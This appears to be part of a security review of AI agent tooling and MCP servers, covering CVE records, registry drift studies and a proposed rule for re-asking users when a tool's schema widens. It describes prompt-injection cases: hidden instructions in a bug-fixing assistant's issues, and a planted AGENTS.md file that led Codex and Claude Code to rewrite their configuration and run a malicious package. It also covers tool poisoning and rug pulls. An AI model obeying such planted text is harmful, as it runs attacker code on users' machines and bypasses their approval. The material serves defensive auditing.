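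An allowlist can fail too, if its entries permit more than their names suggest. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, 2026) describes an assistant for fixing software bugs whose terminal tool accepted only approved commands. Its developers had excluded commands they considered dangerous and banned certain options for the rest. But they had approved commands by name without establishing everything each one could do, and several had lesser-known features that could start other programs. The tool also skipped its list of banned patterns once a command had matched the allowlist.

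For tools that fetch web content, the risky parameter is the address. An input schema can check that the address is well formed, but not where it leads. If an MCP server fetches any address it receives, an attacker who steers the agent can carry out *server-side request forgery*, making the server contact machines inside the organisation's network that outsiders can't reach directly.

Five organisations have fixed this flaw in their MCP servers, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). They are Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. An independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported the flaw to all five. In May he had predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would make this mistake, and the five fixes support his prediction.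 They don't show how common the mistake is, because he was looking for it. He also says that five US federal MCP servers have unresolved findings.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540*, Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases cleaned the parameters it received, but the component that sent the requests did not properly control redirects, so a request could start at one address and end at another. Google's fix checks the destination against lists of allowed and blocked network addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documentation, and according to Mohiuddin, only one checked the address against an allowlist. IBM reports that Langflow had a guard against request forgery, but the code that connects to model providers never called it. An auditor who confirms that such a guard exists therefore still needs to check each route by which a tool can reach the network.

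### Ten records side by side

The table draws on vendors' bulletins and public vulnerability databases, including a record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. The ten entries are examples and do not show how common each type of flaw is.

| Identifier | Component | What became reachable | Fix and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18236 | Google ADK, tool confirmation | Tools that the agent had no authority to run | Repair in source code; record of 29 July 2026 | NVD |
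| CVE-2026-18830 | Amazon AgentCore, agent service | The agent's tools, bypassing the model's controls | Repaired by AWS; bulletin of 4 August 2026 | AWS |
| CVE-2026-4810 | Google ADK, server | Running code without a login | 1.28.1; 13 April 2026 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-13448 | Langflow, public workflows | Components that run code, without a login | 1.10.2; 17 July 2026 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-8446 | Langflow, MCP composer | A protected MCP address, without a login | 1.11.0; 31 July 2026 | IBM |
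| CVE-2026-17623 | Langflow, MCP server settings | Any command on the server | 1.11.0; 31 July 2026 | IBM |
| CVE-2026-9077 | Langflow, links to code editors | The editors' own MCP settings | 1.11.0; 31 July 2026 | IBM |
| CVE-2026-12530 | Amazon AgentCore, Python library | Shell commands inside the sandbox | Bulletin of 17 June 2026; second repair in 1.18.1 | AWS |
| CVE-2026-14540 | Google MCP Toolbox, web requests | Internal network addresses | Affects 0.3.0 to 1.4.0; fixed by October 2026 | NVD |
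| CVE-2026-11624 | Google MCP Toolbox, origin check | The server, from unapproved websites | 0.25.0, with new settings; 2026 | CIRCL's *CVE-2026-11624* |

A Langflow operator who upgraded to 1.10.2 in mid-July had to upgrade again to 1.11.0 two weeks later and to 1.13.0 in October. The ADK server's record is ambiguous about whether 1.28.1 is fixed, because it lists versions "through 1.28.1" as affected but also lists 1.28.1 as the repaired version.

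### What larger collections show

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) reports a search of the CVE catalogue for entries about MCP from January 2025 to February 2026. The search returned 119 entries, but many used the abbreviation for something else, such as a part of the Linux kernel. Removing these, along with duplicates and incomplete entries, left 24.

Of the 24 flaws, 21 were rated critical or high severity. Eleven were in MCP servers, eight in clients and five in development kits, the libraries that programmers use to build both. The researchers attributed 18 to poor input checking, four to poor access control and three to gaps in the protocol itself, with some overlap. The most common type, with seven cases, was command injection, in which an input becomes part of a command. Three of the critical flaws are in one product, Anthropic's server for the version-control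 program Git. With so few flaws, one researcher's interest in one product can shift the proportions, and He and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about all MCP software.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 295 GitHub security advisories that mentioned language models or related software. It found no new type of coding error. The most common categories included code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data.

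They then labelled 100 of the advisories by hand, using a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Twenty fell under "excessive agency", OWASP's name for giving a model too much autonomy or too many permissions, and 18 under prompt injection. The most common label, with 44, was supply chain, which covers compromised or vulnerable dependencies, models and data. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label.

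The labelling had to be done by hand because GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model is involved. They classify flaws by how the code fails, using categories that predate agents. Anyone who wants to find every published case of a tool exposed by accident therefore has to read the descriptions. The mismatched categories of the two Semantic Kernel flaws are another example of this problem.

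Flaws in ordinary libraries make the search harder still, because the public record of such a flaw may name only the library, so a search for agent frameworks would miss it. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) matched agent tools, MCP servers and the libraries they depend on with known open-source vulnerabilities, and found 52 cases in 49 projects. For each case, the researchers set up the conditions the flaw needed, ran a complete agent task, and traced what happened in the tool and what reached the model.

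The totals also depend heavily on how much each project publishes. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines 470 advisories for one open-source personal assistant, almost twenty times as many as He and colleagues found for all of MCP. On one day in October, IBM published records for 29 Langflow flaws in addition to the four in its bulletin. A project with hundreds of advisories may be badly built, but it may also have attracted many researchers and disclosed what they found.

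### Development kits that accept what the specification forbids

A fault in an official development kit can spread to every server and client built with it. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript kits with the November 2025 revision of the MCP specification. Their program compared each rule in the specification's machine-readable schema of permitted messages with the checks in the kit's code. For rules written in ordinary prose, it selected the relevant functions and asked a language model whether a required check was missing. It then tested the suspected gaps, for instance by sending the kit a message that broke the rule.

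This last step removed many false alarms. Of the 44 gaps suggested by the schema comparison, 27 were real. Of the 39 suggested by the language model, five were real, and the others were often false alarms because another part of the kit made the check. The kits' developers reproduced and confirmed these 32 gaps, 13 in Python and 19 in TypeScript.

Most of these gaps are modest. In fifteen of them, the kit accepts web addresses without checking their format. In another, it accepts 1001 for a preference that must lie between 0 and 1. These gaps don't give a model new tools, but they let malformed data into programs whose developers may have relied on the kit to reject it. The five gaps in the prose rules matter more for what an agent can do, because they include a missing authorisation check and incomplete enforcement of the features that the client and server agreed to use.

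Existing tests had found none of the 32. Both kits passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite and scored 96 and 94 on an independent one. Both suites test a running server from outside and mostly send it correct messages, so they seldom check whether it rejects incorrect ones. A passing grade therefore shows an auditor that a server handles normal traffic properly, but shows little about what else it accepts.

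Sun and colleagues also sent harmless malformed messages to 32 public servers built in TypeScript. All 32 accepted two malformed addresses in the descriptive details that client and server exchange when they connect. Of the 21 servers that could handle requests for a resource, 15 rejected a request with a malformed identifier, so some developers had evidently added their own checks. The study predates the stateless revision of July 2026, but most servers that Wang and colleagues could observe in November still answered only in the old way.

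### What a CVE record leaves out

CVE records cover only reported flaws in named products, but what an agent can access also depends on settings, which can't be determined from a version number. Google's fix for the origin check in MCP Toolbox added two settings that can restrict who connects. Both allow everything by default so that existing installations keep working, and the server prints a warning at startup. If an operator upgrades but ignores the warning, a scanner that compares version numbers will report the flaw as fixed even though the server still accepts the same connections.

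Similarly, Langflow logged every visitor in automatically by default until version 1.13, and CVE records don't show which operators had left that setting on.

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products, a kind of product that seldom appears in the catalogue. They had access to the code of at least the first, and they reported their findings privately to the developers. They describe cases in detail but give no counts. Two products are too few to show how common such faults are, but formal security reviews had not prevented the faults they found.

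The first product was the bug-fixing assistant. Anyone allowed to open an issue (a public bug report) could hide instructions in its text that a person reading the page wouldn't see. The assistant's developers had reasoned that a user who asked it to handle an issue consented to everything it then did. The company's monitoring didn't flag the researchers' activity because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

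The second product was a platform where customers built their own chatbots. It included a tool builder that ran any Python code a customer wrote, and a debugging page that ran those tools without involving the model. Its developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying a chatbot. The tool builder worked as designed, but it was dangerous because it ran in a container with unrestricted internet access and files left over from earlier sessions.

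Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026 and found allowlists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which takes precedence. Even a careful user can write a valid policy that permits more than they intended. An automatic audit of the configuration may pass that policy because the software enforces it exactly as written.

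## How does the tool set change after it has been approved?

An audit describes an agent's tools only as they were at the time. Later changes can make the tools advertised to the model, or the effects it can cause through them, differ from what the auditor approved. This is called *drift*. The cause is often just an update, not a flaw of the kind recorded in the CVE catalogue, and the agent's own developers may have changed nothing.

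### A package fetched at each launch

When an MCP server runs on the user's own machine, the client's configuration often contains a command that downloads the server's package from a public index, such as npm for JavaScript, and starts the server. If the command doesn't name a version, the download tool will normally pick the newest release, so the agent can later start with tools that nobody has reviewed. Developers can prevent this by writing the approved version into the command, which is called *pinning*.

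A pinned package can still behave differently later, because it may call an outside service or load unpinned packages. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same test inputs to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the version pins stayed the same, three of them after a reinstall at the same versions.

### A list that changes while the server runs

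A server can also add tools while an agent is using it. The Model Context Protocol's guide to its Python development kit describes a task-tracking server with a tool called `enable_reports`. When the model calls this tool, the server adds another, `sprint_report`, and sends a notice that its tool list has changed. Once the client fetches the new list, the model has expanded its own tool set through an ordinary tool call. According to the guide, developers don't need to check whether any client is listening for the notice.

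The move to stateless operation also changes tool definitions. Servers that used to remember something between calls now give out an identifier and receive it back as an ordinary tool argument. Model Context Protocol (2026) also deprecates Roots, which clients used to tell servers which folders to work in. One suggested replacement is a tool parameter, which may let the model choose a folder that the application used to choose.

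### An address that moves to another host

The operator of a remote server can replace everything behind its web address without leaving a public trace. The operator can also publish a new address under the server's existing name in the registry. A client that looks up the name again will then connect to a different machine, possibly one owned by somebody else. A client that stored the old address will keep using it until somebody changes the setting.

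Of the 991 registry entries whose history Wang and colleagues could retrieve, only six listed a different address a month later.

### Plugins and skills that update

An agent *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. A plugin for an agent application may bundle skills, tools and server settings, and if the application installs updates automatically, all of these can change at once. A revised skill can change what an agent does without changing the list of tools. For example, if the agent can already run commands, new instructions may lead it to run different ones.

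Many skills hardly change. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53 per cent of the skills developers had copied into their own projects received no updates afterwards. These copies stay the same, but they also miss any fixes to the original skills. According to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), frequent changes occur mainly in a small group of complex skills closely tied to one project, and most changes are ordinary improvements.

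The changes that do happen are often substantial. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills in 856 code repositories and found that most revisions changed a rule or a procedure. Developers who revised a skill were also more likely than usual to change the agent's configuration files in the same step. An auditor who notices a revised skill should therefore check those files too.

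Version numbers are of limited help in tracking changes. Only one of the marketplaces covered by *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), ClawHub, provides them. On ClawHub, 969 software engineering skills had a single version and one had 72, but some of the long release histories contained no substantive changes.

### A configuration file that gains a server

Coding agents read their list of MCP servers from configuration files, some of which are in the project's own folder. A colleague can add a server there in good faith, and everyone who fetches the latest version of the project gets the new entry. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, reports that three widely used coding agents treat a user's approval of a folder as covering all later changes to its files, and that the vendors closed Mindgard's reports about this.

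An agent can also be led to change the configuration itself. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes how the company, which sells monitoring for agents, stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file with this name in the folder where they start and follow it as standing instructions from the developer.

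The planted file contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own configuration, where a coding agent keeps its list of MCP servers. As with Langflow's server settings, anyone who gets an entry added to that list can give the model new tools and start a program on the machine.

Forever Security stopped the customer's agent before any code ran. It then tried the same file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex followed the instructions and ran the malicious package. The company also reproduced the attack with Anthropic's Claude Code. It showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, but nobody established how the file had reached the customer.

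This is a single case from Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, so it can't show how common they are. The conditions for the attack are ordinary, though, since about half of the company's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security also sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to fix, because the agents followed an instruction file as designed. An auditor who rechecks only the tools of approved servers would miss a server added this way, so the check has to start with the configuration file.

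### A census of the official registry

The official MCP registry records each version that a publisher announces, so some of this drift can be measured. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records.

A version record holds the server's short description, the packages to install and the remote addresses. It doesn't hold tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. The census therefore measures changes in descriptions, packages and addresses. A server could gain a tool for deleting files without any change in its registry entry.

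Kraishan compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version. Of these, 4,547 (51.1 per cent) had changed at least one of the three kinds of information. They make up about 21 per cent of the registry.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
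| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |
| Suggested program for starting the package changed | 311 | 3.5% |
| Connection method changed | 84 | 0.9% |
| Package moved to another index | 13 | 0.15% |

A server can appear in several rows. Kraishan calls a change *silent* if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or the destination changes, and found at least one silent change in 40.6 per cent of these servers. Most of these changes are less alarming than the word suggests. Any rewritten description counts, even if the publisher only corrected a spelling mistake, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description.

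The 370 servers that moved to another host are the more serious group, because a client that follows the new address sends its requests, and possibly its users' data, to a different machine. A few servers publish so often that they could distort the count (one had published 1,159 versions), so Kraishan repeated the count with at most 20 comparisons per server, and the share barely changed.

At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release, so a user's review at installation may be out of date within hours. These early changes are consistent with publishers correcting a first attempt.

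Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days up to 28 July 2026 and found much less change across all servers. Three quarters of the entries did not change in that time, and only 11.9 per cent changed within 30 days. The busiest 5 per cent of servers accounted for 61 per cent of changes, and new servers changed most often. Descriptions, which the registry limits to 100 characters, changed within 30 days for only 3.3 per cent of servers. These results are compatible with Kraishan's figure of 51.1 per cent because that figure leaves out every server with only one version.

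Both studies cover only the official registry, which held 49,562 records when Wang and colleagues collected them in October. *Ads for Agents* (2026) searched more widely in November and found 332,130 servers that run only remotely. Nobody has shown that these servers change at the same rate as those in the registry.

### Silent changes and severe findings

Kraishan also fetched the source code of 14,353 servers and searched it for eight classes of weakness, using 31 text patterns. Among the 6,699 servers with scanned code and several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding as those without one (95 per cent confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the number of servers with a severe finding divided by the number without one, so this doesn't mean a severe finding was 2.96 times as likely.

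The link doesn't show that silent changes cause weaknesses, or the reverse. Kraishan thinks both come from careless development. The odds ratio also doesn't adjust for the size or age of the code, although Kraishan found in a separate analysis that larger and older code bases had more severe findings. A server with many releases has also had more chances to change its description. Most severe findings concern servers that accept network connections without proper restrictions, a weakness that a server can have even if its tools never change.

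The scanner's findings are also often wrong. Kraishan checked 294 of them by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes that produced any, and confirmed 56 per cent. For each class, the table gives the *precision* (the share of checked findings that were real) and the share of servers affected before and after correcting for precision.

| Class of weakness | Severity | Precision | Servers flagged | After correction |
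|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed or verified version | Low | 93% | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Passing a caller's login token to another service | High | 79% | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Unauthenticated network exposure | High | 71% | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | Medium | 71% | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | Medium | 38% | 0.69% | 0.26% |
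| Permissions broader than needed | Medium | 24% | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Command or code injection | High | 17% | 1.06% | 0.18% |

Text patterns work well when a single line shows the fault, such as a dependency with no version number, but badly when the fault depends on what the program later does with a value, as in command injection. After correction, the share of servers with a severe weakness falls from 11.1 per cent to about 7.6 per cent. The odds ratio of 2.96 is based on the uncorrected findings.

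Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them contained a real problem. One person did all the labelling, so nobody could measure whether a second reader would have agreed. Unclear cases counted as false alarms.

The eighth class was *tool poisoning*, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. The scanner found no cases, but it had recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, so it could not check the rest for poisoning. Its patterns would also miss instructions in disguised wording.

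### Changes in the tools themselves

To find out how tools change, researchers have to run old versions of servers and list what each one offers. For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm. They started with 1,461 packages and kept only the servers they could run, so the sample favours servers whose publishers kept them working.

Of the tools in the servers' first versions, 32.5 per cent had changed by the latest version and another 22.1 per cent were gone. Servers also tended to add tools and parameters and to lengthen descriptions. Liu and colleagues sorted the changes into 18 patterns, two of which have the same definition. The same six patterns were the most common on npm and on Smithery, a platform that hosts remote servers. The table merges some of the rarer patterns, and its last column covers only what each change could add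 to the model's reach.

| Change | How common | Can it extend the model's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description rewritten | Top six; among the leaders on npm | Not by itself |
| Tool added | Top six; among the leaders on npm | Yes |
| Parameter description rewritten | Top six; among the leaders on Smithery | Not by itself |
| Optional parameter added | Top six; among the leaders on Smithery | Yes |
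| Tool replaced by a new version | Top six | Yes, if the new one does more |
| Description rewritten and optional parameter added | Top six | Yes |
| Limits on a parameter tightened or loosened | Less common | Yes, if loosened |
| Required parameter added | Less common | Yes |
| Parameter switched between optional and required | Less common | Rarely |
| Tool or parameter removed | Less common | Rarely |

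Four of the six leading patterns can therefore let a model do more than an auditor approved, even when the publisher is only improving the product. Adding a parameter is an example of *widening*, a change that makes an input schema accept parameters or values it did not accept before.

Liu and colleagues then tested how such changes affect an agent's work. Many old server versions no longer ran, so they had a language model alter the code of 123 working servers to imitate the changes they had observed. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, and again after three and five rounds of changes. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

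After five rounds, nine of the twelve models scored lower on task completion. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions lowered scores the most, and removing tools or parameters had little effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

An update that is safe for conventional software can still cause an agent to make mistakes. In one failed task, a tool for finding train tickets had gained two optional parameters, for minimum and maximum price. An ordinary program written before the update would have left them out and worked as before, but GPT-5.4 read the new definition, set both prices to zero and found no trains.

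Liu and colleagues also tested three models on 50 real older versions of servers. Scores were 4 to 12 per cent lower than on the current versions. They take this as confirmation that real updates cause the same trouble, but the models did worse on the older versions. Both results would also make sense if agents do best on the version the researchers wrote the tasks for.

### Telling maintenance from attack

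Security researchers call it a *rug pull* when a server becomes harmful after users have come to trust it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms, including a description that changes after review, an address redirected to an attacker's machine, a malicious dependency, and a series of small changes that make a harmless tool dangerous. Each uses a route that publishers also use for ordinary maintenance.

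The registry's data can show which field changed, when it changed, and whether the publisher added, removed or replaced something, but not why. Kraishan assumes that most of the 370 moves to another host were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Bharti, who detected changes by comparing hashes (short fingerprints calculated from the text), notes that a changed hash could equally result from a repair, a new brand name or an attempt to evade a scanner.

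The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, so a stranger can't simply claim a name that its owner has given up. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a server vanished from the registry and came back, and in 43 of them the entry had changed. Someone who had stolen the publisher's account could also make such a change, and the data don't record who controlled the accounts.

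The version histories in *MCPEvol-Bench* include the code, but Liu and colleagues classified changes by their form and did not look for hostile ones. In Forever Security's case, the evidence of an attack came from researchers who had already identified the package as malicious, not from the configuration file.

Because intent is hard to establish, both registry studies recommend reacting to the change itself. Kraishan proposes that the registry store tool definitions, publish the differences between versions, and require users to consent again when a server moves to another host. Until then, clients could record each server's host and a hash of its package at first use, and alert the user if either changes.

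Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, which in July meant about 39 descriptions a day, and scanning the whole registry at regular intervals. An auditor who could recheck 5 per cent of servers, and chose those that had changed most in the past, would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers.

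## Do agent applications notice when a tool gains power?

Both registry studies recommend alerting users when a server's details change. A client could do the same for tool definitions, but publishers revise these so often that many alerts would concern reworded descriptions. Users mainly need to know whether a change lets the model do something it couldn't do before. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027), accepted for a conference in February 2027, proposes a rule for recognising such changes and tests it on real servers. It also examines eight products that work with MCP tools and determines the behaviour of six, none of which asks the user again when a tool's input schema widens.

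### One new parameter

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands and edit files on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the schema for its `execute_command` tool allowed only two parameters, `command` and `timeout_ms`. Version 0.1.35 added a third, `shell`, which accepts any text and lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command.

Every call that was valid before the update stayed valid, so a programmer checking for compatibility would have found nothing wrong. But an organisation might have a policy on which commands the agent may run. Interpreters can read the same line of text differently, so a policy written for one no longer determines what a command will do once the model can pick another.

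Ameur and colleagues call a parameter *authority-bearing* if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. Examples include `shell` and an address to which a service sends its results. Search filters, page numbers and the text of a message usually don't count. Whether a parameter counts depends on what the tool does with the value, so the parameter's name is only a clue.

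### Three rules for asking again

The strictest rule is pinning, where the client asks the user again whenever a tool's definition differs from the approved one. A client can pin the whole definition or only the input schema. Pinning the whole definition also catches instructions planted in the description, but it interrupts the user even when the publisher only fixes a typo there.

Under a compatibility rule, the client prompts the user only if some previously valid calls are no longer valid, so it would accept `shell` without a prompt. Programmers apply this test to software libraries to find out whether their own code will break.

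The rule in *SchemaCaps* asks when the new schema admits something that the old one did not. Web browsers already treat extensions in a similar way, disabling one if an update adds a permission. The three rules give different answers for some possible updates to the calendar agent's `create_event` tool, assuming that its schema rejects undeclared parameters:

| Update to `create_event` | Full pin | Schema pin | Compatibility | *SchemaCaps* |
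|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | Ask | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Lower limit on the number of guests | Ask | Ask | Ask | Accept |
| New optional parameter for attaching a file | Ask | Ask | Accept | Ask |
| New required parameter for the sender's account | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |

### Defining a gain in power

Let Calls(*S*) be the set of all inputs that a schema *S* accepts. An update is compatible if

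Calls(old) ⊆ Calls(new),

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

The new rule reverses the direction and compares *effective values*. A parameter's effective value is whatever the model supplies. If the model supplies nothing, it is the default stated in the schema, and if there is no default, it is a special value, ⊥, which means that the server decides. Let *K* be the set of authority-bearing parameters, and let Eff(*S*) be all the combinations of effective values that the parameters in *K* can take in accepted calls. An update gives the model no new power if

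Eff(new) ⊆ Eff(old).

In Desktop Commander 0.1.34, the schema rejected the `shell` parameter, so its only possible effective value was ⊥ (no value). Version 0.1.35 also allowed any text. Because the new version allows values that the old one didn't, the client should ask the user for approval.

Comparing effective values also reveals changes that comparing accepted inputs would miss. Suppose `create_event` has an optional calendar parameter that defaults to the user's personal calendar, and the publisher changes the default to the team's calendar. The schema still accepts the same inputs, but a call that omits the calendar now writes to the team's calendar.

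The client adds every parameter to *K* unless its own list marks the parameter as harmless. The server cannot influence this list, so a malicious publisher gains nothing by giving a dangerous parameter an innocent name. The drawback is that the client also asks about harmless parameters that are missing from the list.

*K* also covers undeclared fields. A JSON schema can accept or reject fields it doesn't mention, and Ameur and colleagues treat a switch from rejecting to accepting them as a gain in power. Otherwise a publisher could make the schema accept any field in one release and declare a dangerous parameter in the next, which would seem to add nothing new because the schema already accepted it.

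### How the rule decides

The client records the approved schema and the server it came from. When a new definition arrives, the client immediately suspends the tool if the server's launch command or reported name has changed, if the client's own list newly marks a known parameter as harmless, or if a behaviour hint has become more alarming, for instance because the server no longer labels the tool read-only. If none of these applies and the schema is unchanged, the approval stands.

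If the schema has changed, the client checks whether it can compare the parameters one at a time. It can't if the old schema ties them together, for example by requiring at least one of `id` and `full_path`. If the publisher dropped that requirement, the model could omit both, and the server would choose the target. Comparing each parameter separately would not reveal this, so the client suspends the tool and asks. MCP's July revision explicitly permits such constraints, which may make these cases more common.

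The client then checks each parameter. It suspends the tool if a parameter is new, if a required one has become optional, if a default has changed, or if a parameter now accepts an explicit empty value. It also suspends the tool if a parameter that was required or had a default has disappeared, because the server now decides its value. For the remaining parameters, a program checks whether all the values now permitted were permitted before. If some weren't, or if the program can't determine this, the client suspends the tool. If every parameter passes, the client stores the new schema as the approved one and adds a signed entry to its log.

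Ameur and colleagues built a prototype that sits between a client and a local server. It hides a suspended tool from the model and refuses calls to it until the user chooses to approve, restrict or reject the new version. Calls have to wait for the prototype's decisions, most of which take a few hundredths of a second, though the slowest took 10.5 seconds.

They also used the proof checker Coq to prove that if no single update in a series gives new power, the whole series doesn't either. The proof assumes that each comparison is correct, but no program can compare every possible pair of schemas. The comparison program they started from wrongly approved some pairs, so they fixed one known fault and added a random search for counterexamples.

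Their own rule also had gaps. They generated 600 artificial changes, simple enough for a computer to try every relevant input, and 330 of these gave new power. The version the conference's reviewers saw would have accepted 27 of the 330 without confirmation, mostly because it didn't account for removed parameters. The corrected version accepted none of them, and none of 333 in a second set. It also required confirmation for 123 of the 270 harmless changes in the first set, often because the old schema tied parameters together.

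### Widening in real servers

Ameur and colleagues checked whether such changes happen in practice by installing old releases of MCP servers and requesting each one's tool list. They chose the official reference servers and the 15 most downloaded third-party servers on npm that run locally and list their tools without real login details. They used up to 20 releases of each server, published between January 2025 and September 2026. In all, 604 releases of 39 servers returned a tool list.

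A comparison of successive releases showed 1,197 cases in which a tool kept its name but changed its schema. In 580 of these, every old call stayed valid. Of these compatible changes, 412 (71 per cent) widened something, and a client with a compatibility rule would have accepted all 412 automatically.

Many of the 412 may have been harmless, since the count includes every kind of parameter. To find those that mattered most, the researchers first used a program to identify authority-bearing parameters by name, and it flagged 84 changes. Two researchers then labelled 176 parameters by hand without seeing the program's choices, and a third settled disagreements. Their labels confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and added ten that the program had missed, so at least 76 compatible updates added or widened an authority-bearing parameter. The true number may be higher, because the researchers looked for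 missed cases only among newly added parameters.

One of the changes added a parameter to Firecrawl, a service that collects web pages, to set an address that receives notifications. Another, in a server for GitLab, a site for sharing code, added a parameter that selects the target project. The researchers replayed six such updates through the prototype's decision program, using the tool lists from the actual releases. The compatibility rule accepted all six, while pinning and the new rule suspended all six.

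These figures show that compatible updates can extend a model's reach, but not how often this happens across MCP, because the sample isn't random and leaves out remote servers. The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, all third-party, and two of those accounted for 62 of the changes. One, which automates mobile phones, added two parameters for local file paths to 37 tools. The other, which tracks software errors, added a parameter for a regional address to 15 tools.

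### The cost of asking

A user who had approved every tool in the sample would have faced very different numbers of questions under the four policies. The table covers only tools that existed both before and after an update.

| Policy | Questions | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | Changes in behaviour behind the same definition |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | The same, and new descriptions |
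| Ask when old calls break | 617 | The same, and 412 compatible updates that widened something |
| Ask when the schema admits more | 645 | Changes in behaviour, new descriptions, and updates that only narrow the schema |

The full pin's extra 807 questions concern only descriptions and titles. Descriptions can carry planted instructions, and the new rule ignores descriptions, so an application that adopted it would need a separate check for such instructions.

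The new rule produces only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule, but largely about different changes. It flags the 412 widenings, and avoids nearly as many questions by accepting 394 changes that the compatibility rule would have flagged. Those 394 changes allowed nothing new, although some would have broken old calls. A malicious publisher could exploit the new rule by changing a tool's behaviour in the same release as a harmless narrowing. A pin would at least prompt somebody to look at the release.

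The reduction in questions relative to a schema pin also shrinks once new tools are included. The servers added 907 tools during the period, and each triggers a question under every policy. With these included, a schema pin produces 2,104 questions and the new rule 1,552, a reduction of 26 per cent instead of 46.

A longer list of harmless parameters would reduce the number of questions further, but people would have to write and maintain it. Using a program to label parameters by name would have cut the 645 questions to 413, but only three quarters of the parameters it flagged were authority-bearing, and it found at most 60 per cent of all authority-bearing parameters. In a staged test, the program missed a change that widened the choice of where to deploy software, because it did not classify the parameter's name, `env`, as risky.

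Nobody has tested how users would respond to these questions. Ameur and colleagues warn that 645 questions in 21 months may lead people to approve them without reading. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* calls this problem *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly approve commands pay less attention to them. The number of questions therefore measures the burden on users but doesn't show how many dangerous updates they would stop.

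According to the security company Mindgard, OpenAI gave approval fatigue as a reason for not asking again when a project's settings change. Mindgard replied that these settings seldom change once a project is under way, so prompts would be rare. That argument is less convincing for tool definitions, which the servers in the sample changed often.

### What eight products do

For the survey, Ameur and colleagues built a server that changes one of its tools during a session. The tool, `read_file`, keeps its name and description but loses a restriction on where it may read and gains a parameter for a web address. The server then sends the standard notice that its tools have changed. In the tests of development kits, the client fetched the new tool list and called the tool with a value that only the new schema accepts.

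They ran four products and read their source code. They only read the source code of a fifth, and relied on documentation for three others. The results describe the versions available on 30 September 2026.

| Product | Evidence | What happens when a schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript kit 1.31.0 | Run | It sends the new kind of call without comparing definitions |
| MCP's Python kit 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | Run | It sends the new kind of call |
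| Vercel's AI SDK 7.0.123 | Run | It accepts the change by default; an optional check reports it |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Run | It gives no warning, because it pins only the description |
| VS Code 1.139.1 | Source only | Earlier approvals still apply, because they follow the tool's name |
| Claude Code 2.1.285 | Documentation only | It fetches the new list, and permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop 2.16120.0 | Documentation only | Not determinable |
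| Cursor 3.22 | Documentation only | Not determinable |

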